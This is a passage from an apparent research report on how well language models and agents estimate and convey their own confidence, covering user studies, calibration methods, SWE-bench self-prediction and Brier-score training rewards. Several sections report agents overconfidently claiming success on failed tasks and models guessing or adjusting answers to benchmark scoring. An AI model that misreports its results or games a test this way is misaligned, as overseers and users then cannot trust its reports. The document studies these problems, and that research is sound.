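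The study had 301 participants and used three older models from OpenAI and Google. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated that chance. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

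People may overestimate the models' accuracy by less in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose an unusually large share of questions on which the models were unsure, so that the study covered every level of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right. People who expected the accuracy they were used to would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that depends on how they rank the answers, not on how high their estimates are overall.

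In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. They assigned the wording regardless of the model's internal confidence, so some readers saw "I am sure" attached to a low-confidence answer. Readers' confidence rose with each more certain phrase, so false certainty in the text can mislead them.

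Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence. For one model, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and a bare statement of the answer and confidence had about 9. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference too small to show that either was better.

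To estimate the effect of wording that accurately conveys a model's internal confidence, the researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match it. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, as they had little knowledge to fall back on. When they rejected a model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Accurate wording would probably help more if a doubtful reader could consult an expert or look up the answer.

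The effect of a phrase also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual people difficult geography questions and only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They were more likely to rely on the model despite an expression of doubt when it was in Japanese than when it was in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers use such phrases commonly and read less doubt into them. The models also expressed doubt more often in Japanese, but this had no net benefit because readers discounted it more.

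Rathi and colleagues also point out that people rely even more on a plain answer, with no statement of confidence, than on one that expresses certainty. A developer who removes all such statements may therefore increase reliance on the model.

### Highlighted words, labels and percentages

A display can attach uncertainty to a whole answer, to each step in the reasoning or to each word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these three forms with a display that showed no uncertainty. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model, and they could also open links or search the web. Half of the model's answers were wrong.

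Highlighting the words a model was uncertain about raised people's rate of agreement with it to 73%, from 67% with no uncertainty display. The researchers found no sign that the extra agreement was limited to correct answers. People may have agreed more because they took the unhighlighted words to be reliable. Word-level uncertainty is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true, since a model may be uncertain whether to write "doctor" or "physician" even when its medical advice is correct.

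When a diagram showed a separate uncertainty figure for each reasoning step, people agreed with the model no more often, but they opened fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They also became less confident in their own answers, as did people who saw one figure for the whole answer. Participants were 66% accurate with no uncertainty display and between 62% and 65% accurate with each of the three displays, and the differences were not significant. Each display used a different method to calculate uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a display's form from the effect of its figures. Villavicencio and colleagues also suspect that the model's overconfidence limited how much any display could help.

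The phrasing of a warning can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

The largest of these experiments had 5,151 participants and tested both accurate and misleading confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each person a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. Many screenshots indicated high or low confidence, whether or not the answer was right. The indicator was a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about how well the sources agreed.

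People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence indicator and the correctness of the answer therefore had similarly small effects on the ratings. Warren and colleagues found no evidence that the indicator's effect depended on whether the answer was right, so marking a wrong answer as high confidence probably made it a little more believable.

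Participants' initial trust was lowest with percentages and highest with simple labels, though the difference was small. The experiment did not show that labels made judgments more accurate, so they may not be the better format. None of the formats affected trust once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, but a patient choosing a dose would not have that information in time. The participants also had nothing at stake and made no decision, so the experiment measured belief rather than reliance.

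In separate interviews, Warren and colleagues found that eight chatbot users disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One woman assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. BAE's sample messages for operators are harder to misread in these ways because they give the conditions and the number of attempts. None of these experiments tested such a message.

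## How well language models predict whether they will succeed

The meaning of a language model's confidence percentage depends on which of four methods developers use to obtain it. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, ask the model to state a number, measure how often repeated answers agree, or train a small program on the model's internal activity. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on short questions. Predicting whether a model will complete a long task, such as repairing a faulty program, is more like the robot forecasts, and the results there are much worse.

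### Four ways to obtain a confidence figure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, its confidence can be measured as the probability it assigns to the letter it picks. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, report that this measure remained the dominant one for answers in a fixed format, although their own method did better in their tests.

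Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is a sentence. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 50% and "It is Paris" 45%, it assigns 95% to the same answer, but neither wording has more than 50%. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that token probabilities mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to say it. Companies that sell access to models also often withhold them.

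Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase in the model's answer, such as "85%", that states how likely the answer is to be right. Anyone can ask for it, so tests of commercial models often rely on it. But the stated confidence may depend on the wording of the request as well as on the chance of being right.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids both problems. In the best-known version, semantic entropy, software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. SRI applied the same entropy formula to its agent's action probabilities, then divided the result by its maximum.

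Suppose a user asks ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers give 1932, three give 1933 and one gives 1923. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different dates would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. *HalluScan* (2026) also divides by the maximum, which gives 0.39 here.

Ten identical answers have a semantic entropy of zero even if all ten are wrong, so checking for agreement doesn't catch errors the model makes consistently. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) therefore describes semantic entropy as a test for confabulations (answers the model makes up), which are only one kind of false output.

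The method also needs many answers to each question. If a model gives a different date 10% of the time, ten answers will still all agree in about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). To turn an entropy of 0.90 into a probability of being right, developers need a record of past questions that shows how often the most common answer was correct at that level of disagreement.

A probe is a small program that predicts something from a model's internal activations. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains one to predict semantic entropy, so the model doesn't have to generate the extra answers. A probe that only learns to predict agreement would also miss errors the model makes consistently. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trains probes to predict whether small coding models completed their tasks. The method records the activations at the end of each action, compresses the record of a run to 64 numbers, and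 fits a simple formula that turns them into a probability of success. It requires runs with known results and, like MindfuL's check on a network's strategy, access to the activations.

### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested how well models at the AI company Anthropic could judge their own answers. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, a model proposed an answer and then estimated how likely it was to be true, a method that Steyvers and colleagues later used for trivia. These estimates were better when the model first saw many of its own answers to the same question.

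The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer to a question, whether they would get it right. This ability partly generalized to new kinds of tasks, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. Like Robot C, a model could therefore distinguish easier questions from harder ones but give the wrong percentages.

On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's token probabilities matched its success rate closely before post-training and much less closely afterward, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One likely reason for the change is that post-training rewards different things from the earlier training. A model learning to predict text gets its best expected score by assigning the true probabilities, as a forecaster does under the Brier score. Post-training mostly rewards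 the answers that people or grading programs prefer, so a confident answer can be rewarded even when an uncertain one would be more accurate. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites later studies in which reinforcement learning made overconfidence worse. Developers have since tried directly training models to express their confidence honestly.

### Short questions in 2026

The best models now give fairly good probabilities on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered physical puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from famous books, and facts a model should have no access to, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

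| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guessing, stated as 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, would have scored better by always reporting 50%.

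The two best models and the volunteer scored nearly the same but differed in how well they assessed themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so reporting 82.7% every time would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was 28% lower. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, which gives 0.208 by the same calculation, and the volunteer's actual score was half that. The volunteer therefore had a better idea than Gemini of which answers were correct, despite getting fewer right. (The paper's four category scores for the volunteer average 66%, not 70.5%, but that doesn't change the comparison.) However, one person with a minute per question and an internet connection is weak evidence about people in general.

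The mix of questions also makes it easier than in ordinary use to tell which ones a model will get right. A forecaster can do well by noticing that arithmetic is answerable and the color of a kiosk isn't. On the supposedly unknowable questions, several of the better models gave themselves a 25% chance of being right but were right far more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence, but it also suggests that the answer choices contained clues.

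### Why long tasks are different

An agent built on a language model repeatedly takes an action, such as opening a file or running a program, and uses the result to choose the next one. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and any error ruins the task. If errors are independent, its chance of completing the task is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. High confidence in the latest action is therefore a poor guide to success on the whole task, but *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assess only the final action.

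Token probabilities also leave out much of what can go wrong. A search may return an outdated document, or a tool may fail without an error message. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) explains that a confidence estimate for an agent has to cover the model, its tools and its surroundings together. Measuring agreement between runs would mean repeating the entire task, which takes much more computation and is sometimes impossible, for example when the task includes emailing a customer. The paper's method needs only a single run. It breaks the claim "the agent completed the task" into smaller claims, estimates confidence in each from the record of the run, and combines the results.

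Most tests of agents simply ask the model for a percentage.

### Forecasts before the work begins

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 1,140 short programming tasks. Before a model wrote any code for a task, they asked it for its chance of solving the task in one attempt. They warned it in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake.

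Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's successive Claude models improved in both calibration and discrimination. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, the private working that some models produce before answering, because a model could have used it to solve the task before making its forecast. The results may therefore understate what those models can do in normal use.

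In a second experiment, the forecasts had financial consequences. A model received nine job offers in a row and could decline any offer. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and it saw the results of the jobs it had accepted. Half of the tasks were within its ability, so on average it would earn nothing by accepting every job and 50 cents per offer by accepting only the jobs it could do.

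OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier, accepting about half the offers by the fifth, and its profits rose. But its discrimination did not improve, which may seem odd. Expected profit per offer is

0.5*a* − 0.5*b*,

where *a* is the share of solvable tasks the model accepts and *b* the share of unsolvable ones. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the unsolvable ones earns 5 cents per offer. If it raises its standard and accepts 62% and 38%, it earns 12 cents, with about the same ability to tell the two kinds apart. The gain comes from correcting a bias, as with Robot C.

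All the models still predicted success more than half the time after repeated failures. But each model consistently accepted jobs when its stated confidence was above some level and declined them when it was below, which is evidence that the stated figures were connected to the models' behavior. Most of the lost money was due to poor estimates rather than poor decisions based on them.

For most of the models in the experiment, the researchers drew the solvable tasks from 271 that every model had solved and the unsolvable ones from 193 that every model had failed. A model could therefore do well by recognizing tasks that are hard for language models in general, without estimating how its own ability differed from the others'.

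### Forecasts as the work proceeds

Barkan and colleagues then tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs for agents to fix. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and updated its estimated chance of success after each one. The researchers told each model in the prompt that it would be judged on its estimates, not its fixes.

Most estimates did not improve much as the models gained experience of the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. Four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after the work than at the first step. The Sonnet models got better at this early on and then got worse, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve but later rose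 slowly on tasks they failed too. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used harder tasks and newer models. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes 107 lines in about four files. A second copy of the same model estimated the first copy's chance of success at several points. Before the work began, it could read the program's files but not run or change anything. During the work, it received the record so far, and afterward it reviewed the finished repair. In one version of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

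The table gives the average predicted success rate, with discrimination in parentheses.

| Model | Actual success | Before | Three-quarters through | After | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

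GPT, Gemini and Claude all predicted their own success less accurately than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Their best scores, before or after the work, were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude.

Kaddour and colleagues point out that forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures better than ordinary reviews afterward, even though the reviewer had more information. The difference went the same way for all three models but was not statistically significant for any of them, and with only 22 to 35 successes per model it may be chance. One case shows how a review could be less accurate than a forecast. Before an attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it couldn't confirm the setting's exact name. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading the finished code, which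 looked sensible, but the attempt had failed.

Confidence usually fell during the work, on both successes and failures. Claude's fell slightly further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would have stopped more of the good runs than the bad ones. Gemini was the exception, as its discrimination between successes and failures rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point.

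The two studies' results for Claude seem to conflict, since it became more confident during the work in one and less confident in the other. The most likely reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the job for the estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy, which they gave the record of the work and prompted to consider signs of confusion. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. The Barkan and Kaddour studies also used different tasks and models, so only a direct comparison could settle why their results differ.

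### What a second opinion adds

Suppose a company accepts any repair that a reviewing model rates at least 70% likely to work and sends the rest to a person. Across the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' test, about 28 repairs in 100 worked. In ordinary reviews, the models rated 72% of the failed repairs that highly, so the company would accept about 52 bad repairs in every 100 tasks. Having the models search for bugs would reduce that to about 32, but it raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

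For Claude and Gemini, the search lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, so it may have found real faults. For GPT, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on both. A standard correction based on past results would do that with less computation. When Kaddour and colleagues applied one to GPT's ordinary reviews, the calibration error fell from 42 points to 1. But a discrimination score of 0.58 means the forecasts only weakly separate successes from failures, so the correction would mostly move every forecast close to GPT's average success rate of 35%. That makes the reviewer accurate in the same way as Robot A.

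Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either, because they can agree and still be wrong. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction about whether they would succeed before attempting a task, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### The length of a run as a hidden clue

Even an estimate that improves during the work may contain less information than it seems to. Suppose successful runs usually end within 10 steps, while failed ones continue to a limit of 50. A confidence estimate that starts at 100% and drops two points per step would separate most steps of the successful runs from most steps of the failed ones without using any information about the task. It would be useless at step 5, when it would be the same for both kinds of run.

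*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measured this effect with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on two text-based games and a simulated online shop. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output had a discrimination score of 0.79 to 0.86, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.46 to 0.58. Hathidara therefore recommends comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step.

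Neither of the coding studies fully meets that standard. Barkan and colleagues compared tasks after the same number of tool calls, which removes the simplest form of the problem, but made only one attempt at each task. Kaddour and colleagues made their estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run, so the reviewer could see whether the halfway point had come after a few steps or many. A monitor in real use couldn't make estimates at those points, because nobody knows in advance how long a run will last.

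The small model's near-chance score is also hard to interpret. In one test on the shopping task, the untrained model gave its confidence in the required form only 8% of the time, and the software recorded every missing figure as 50%, which made a score near 0.5 almost inevitable. The score therefore can't show how good the model's confidence would have been if it had stated it. Its token probabilities were more informative than its statements in all three settings, as Steyvers and colleagues found with readers of chatbot answers. After training on the final results of past runs, its statements became more informative than its token probabilities.

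### Mistaking a clean run for a success

Some overconfidence probably comes from the kind of feedback an agent gets. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that handled tasks in business-management software by writing code. The software returned an error when the agent misspelled a field name, so the agent could fix the mistake. But code that carried out a poor business decision or broke a company policy still ran without any warning. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. The paper suggests that training on coding tasks, where tests pass or fail, teaches a model to assume it has done a task well if its code runs.

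*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident because the results are noisy. A search nearly always returns something, and a page that looks relevant can raise the agent's confidence even if it doesn't answer the question.

The Utah robot's progress checkers had a related weakness, which its alignment checkers helped compensate for. A language-model agent could have similar checkers, such as a program that checks whether a purchase follows company policy. But engineers would have to write them for each kind of task, and people often use these agents to avoid specifying every task in advance.

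The coding tests have the opposite weakness. They count a repair as a failure if it doesn't pass the benchmark's hidden tests, but a badly written test can reject a repair that works. In that case the model was right to be confident and the score is wrong. Bad tests could explain some of the gap between predicted and actual success, but GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate would be near 70% only if they caused about half of its 65 failures.

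### The newest models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested leading models available in September 2026. On a quiz about charts, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and its average stated confidence was 97.9%, which looks like excellent calibration. Anthropic's Fable 5 was equally accurate, but its average stated confidence was only 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 97.8%. Its errors were mostly on the simpler questions, so it may have misread certain charts in a way it couldn't detect.

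A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on an easy quiz by accident, since a constant 98% would have matched just as well. Sánchez's harder test had 41 questions about a collection of financial documents, and the models had to search for the evidence. When irrelevant documents surrounded the ones they needed, accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%. On questions that required five linked searches, it fell to 38–71%. Sánchez writes that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

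For two models, running out of search budget was also a sign that an answer was less likely to be right. GPT-5.6 Sol was still searching when its budget ran out in 20% of the attempts with irrelevant documents, and the software then made it answer. It got 44% of those answers right, compared with 88% of the answers it gave before running out. Fable 5 ran out in 55% of attempts and got 72% of those right, compared with 87% of the rest. An operator could use an exhausted budget as a warning without asking the model for a percentage. It may only mark the harder questions, but it would still help an operator decide which answers to check. The other four models almost never ran out, so this warning would not help with them.

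Sánchez works alone at Toryx, a company that plans to apply the same test to defense staff work. The comparison between models is tentative because the study used one set of invented documents, and an audit of its grading software found that several conclusions depended on how the software marked answers.

Models could also appear to get better at self-assessment only because they get better at the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after its work on SWE-bench Pro tasks averaged 73%. If a later model gave the same estimates and succeeded at 73% of the tasks, its average confidence would match its success rate. Its discrimination could still be 0.58, so a person would have little idea which 27 of every 100 repairs to reject.

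### Defense and intelligence funding

Defense sponsors have funded some research on language-model uncertainty, but not all the work most relevant to CAML. Barkan and colleagues, for example, credit their funding to a training program for AI-safety researchers. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) credits the Office of Naval Research, which also funded the Utah group's work on robots. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), a study of training for calibration, credits the Army Research Office, a DARPA award and a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Both papers also list civilian sponsors. The acknowledgments list the awards without their purposes, so they don't show that the military asked for these particular methods.

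IARPA has made a more direct request through BENGAL, a two-year program that began in 2026, which it describes as an effort to measure and reduce the weaknesses of language models. One of the program's topics is detecting false or unsupported output while limiting harm to a model's ability to draw plausible inferences as much as possible. Siebel School's *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* describes a funded project with the same two aims, involving the University of Illinois and Columbia University.

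A model that only repeated its source documents would make few unsupported statements, but an intelligence analyst often wants to know what the documents imply. If one report places a truck at a border crossing and another places it at a weapons depot a day later, it is plausible that the truck carried weapons, but neither report alone supports that inference. A detector that flagged every such statement would discard useful inferences along with errors, so the detector would need to estimate how likely each statement is to be true.

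## Training and testing language models to admit uncertainty

The kind of detector IARPA wants examines text a model has already written. Developers can also try to make the model itself express doubt by changing what they reward in training and testing. Most of the best-known tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that such errors persist largely because of how the industry scores its tests.

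Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, answering has an expected score of 0.6, and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, beats abstaining. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the expected score of answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. For a chance *p* of being right and a penalty *L*, answering pays when

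*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

A penalty of 1 therefore sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The same rule gave a 75% threshold for the robot whose failures did three times as much harm as its successes did good. (The 2025 paper prints 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, the source of the software repairs that Barkan and colleagues used. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers use such scores to choose training data, designs and finished models, so the tests can encourage guessing even if nobody trains a model on them.

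### Where the false answers come from

Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model would produce falsehoods after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, even if that text contained no errors. Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and the model accepts every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The proof shows that

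share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V*/*E* is the ratio of valid responses to false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in that text, nothing in it leads the model to give the true date more probability than the others. The model rejects the true date along with the false ones, so it misclassifies half the statements. There are 364 false dates and two valid responses (the true date and "I don't know"), so the lower limit is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − δ, or 99.5% − δ.

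A model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ close to 1 if that answer is rare in the training text, so it can make no errors without contradicting the proof. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The "calibration" in this proof concerns how often a kind of text occurs. A model that abstains more often departs from those frequencies but can still state accurate confidence percentages when it answers.

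Developers can estimate how much the training text leaves out from the share of facts that appear in it only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will give false dates for at least about 20% of birthday questions. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used it to estimate how much a sample had missed.

This theory explains invented birthdays better than it explains invented references to books and articles. Web pages, résumés and databases usually repeat real references many times, so the model should have learned them. The later version of the paper suggests that a neural network is less reliable than a database at storing titles. That is plausible, but then counting rare facts would not predict invented references, one of the best-known kinds of error.

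### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added an experiment to the later version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's scores.

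| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut errors by about two-thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer competing on accuracy alone would leave it out. It raised every model's score when each wrong answer carried a 1-point penalty.

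The researchers then used an "open rubric", meaning they stated the scoring rule in each question. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. GPT-5 could therefore hold back some of its worse guesses when told how it would be scored. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering nothing. The scores can't show whether the models misjudged their chances of being right or failed to apply the rule.

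Like semantic entropy, the safeguard misses errors that the model makes consistently. It also takes three runs of the model instead of one, and Kalai and colleagues did not adjust for the extra computing. They present the experiment as a demonstration of how scoring affects incentives, not as a controlled comparison of the four companies' models.

### How much the incentive explains

Neither version of the paper measures how strongly leaderboards influence training. Developers can accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. On the same questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, even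 though most of the popular tests they examined reward guessing. The incentive to guess may have slowed this progress but didn't prevent it.

If a test states the penalty, a model could learn to abstain when it sees scoring instructions and guess when it doesn't, and people rarely include such instructions in ordinary questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without them are closer to normal use. The right penalty also depends on the situation, since inventing an elevator's weight limit could injure someone, while inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that an agent's later tool calls or transactions can amplify an error.

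Scoring answers only as right, wrong or withheld also provides no category for a useful partial answer. For example, a model asked for Kalai's birthday would be more helpful if it correctly said that it was in the autumn than if it abstained.

Penalties are also of little use if a model, like Robot A, can't distinguish the questions it will get right from the others.

### Rewarding an accurate percentage

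A model can also answer every question and state its confidence, leaving the user to decide which answers to accept. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with funding from a DARPA program called AIQ and a laboratory that MIT runs with IBM. Their reward for each answer is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

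where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single forecast.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the chance of being right is 60%, the expected rewards are

stating 60%: 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.36,

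stating 100%: 0.6 − (0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1²) = 0.20.

Training that rewards only correct answers would give an average reward of 0.6 in either case, so the model has no reason to state 60%. Under the new reward, a model that states its true chance *p* receives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This average rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

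The reward needs both terms because, with the confidence term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, that response earns 0, compared with 0.36 for the honest answer above.

Some proper scoring rules would still encourage the trick. The logarithmic rule, for example, adds the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would then earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, less than the 0 earned by an absurd answer given with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version avoids this problem, and that other rules with bounded penalties can too. The proof identifies the behavior that maximizes the reward, but experiments are needed to show how close training gets to it.

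### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one needed paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had too little evidence. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

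They compared training on the new reward with ordinary training for correct answers. They also trained a second model of the same size to estimate whether the ordinary model's answers were right. The table gives accuracy, discrimination (where 0.5 is chance) and expected calibration error.

| Method | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: discrimination | Familiar: calibration error | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: discrimination | Unfamiliar: calibration error |
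|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 points | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40 points |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 points | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Ordinary reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 7 points | 53.9% | 0.58 | 24 points |
| New reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 points | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 points |

The ordinary model's stated confidence was almost useless for judging whether its answers were right. Its Brier score on familiar questions was 0.37, equal to its error rate, and it would have scored the same by stating 100% confidence every time. Training with the new reward made its stated confidence much more reliable, with little loss of accuracy in its answers.

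The model's calibration improved more than its usefulness for choosing between answers. On familiar questions its Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 if it had stated 62% every time. The missing paragraphs also provide a clue that an ordinary question may lack. A model can learn to lower its confidence when it can't find the evidence, which is valuable but a narrower skill than judging its own knowledge.

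On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, but it was still off by an average of 21 points. When asked the same question several times, the model could even give contradictory answers with high confidence in each. For example, it might give 70% confidence to each of two birthdays for the same person, which adds up to an impossible 140%.

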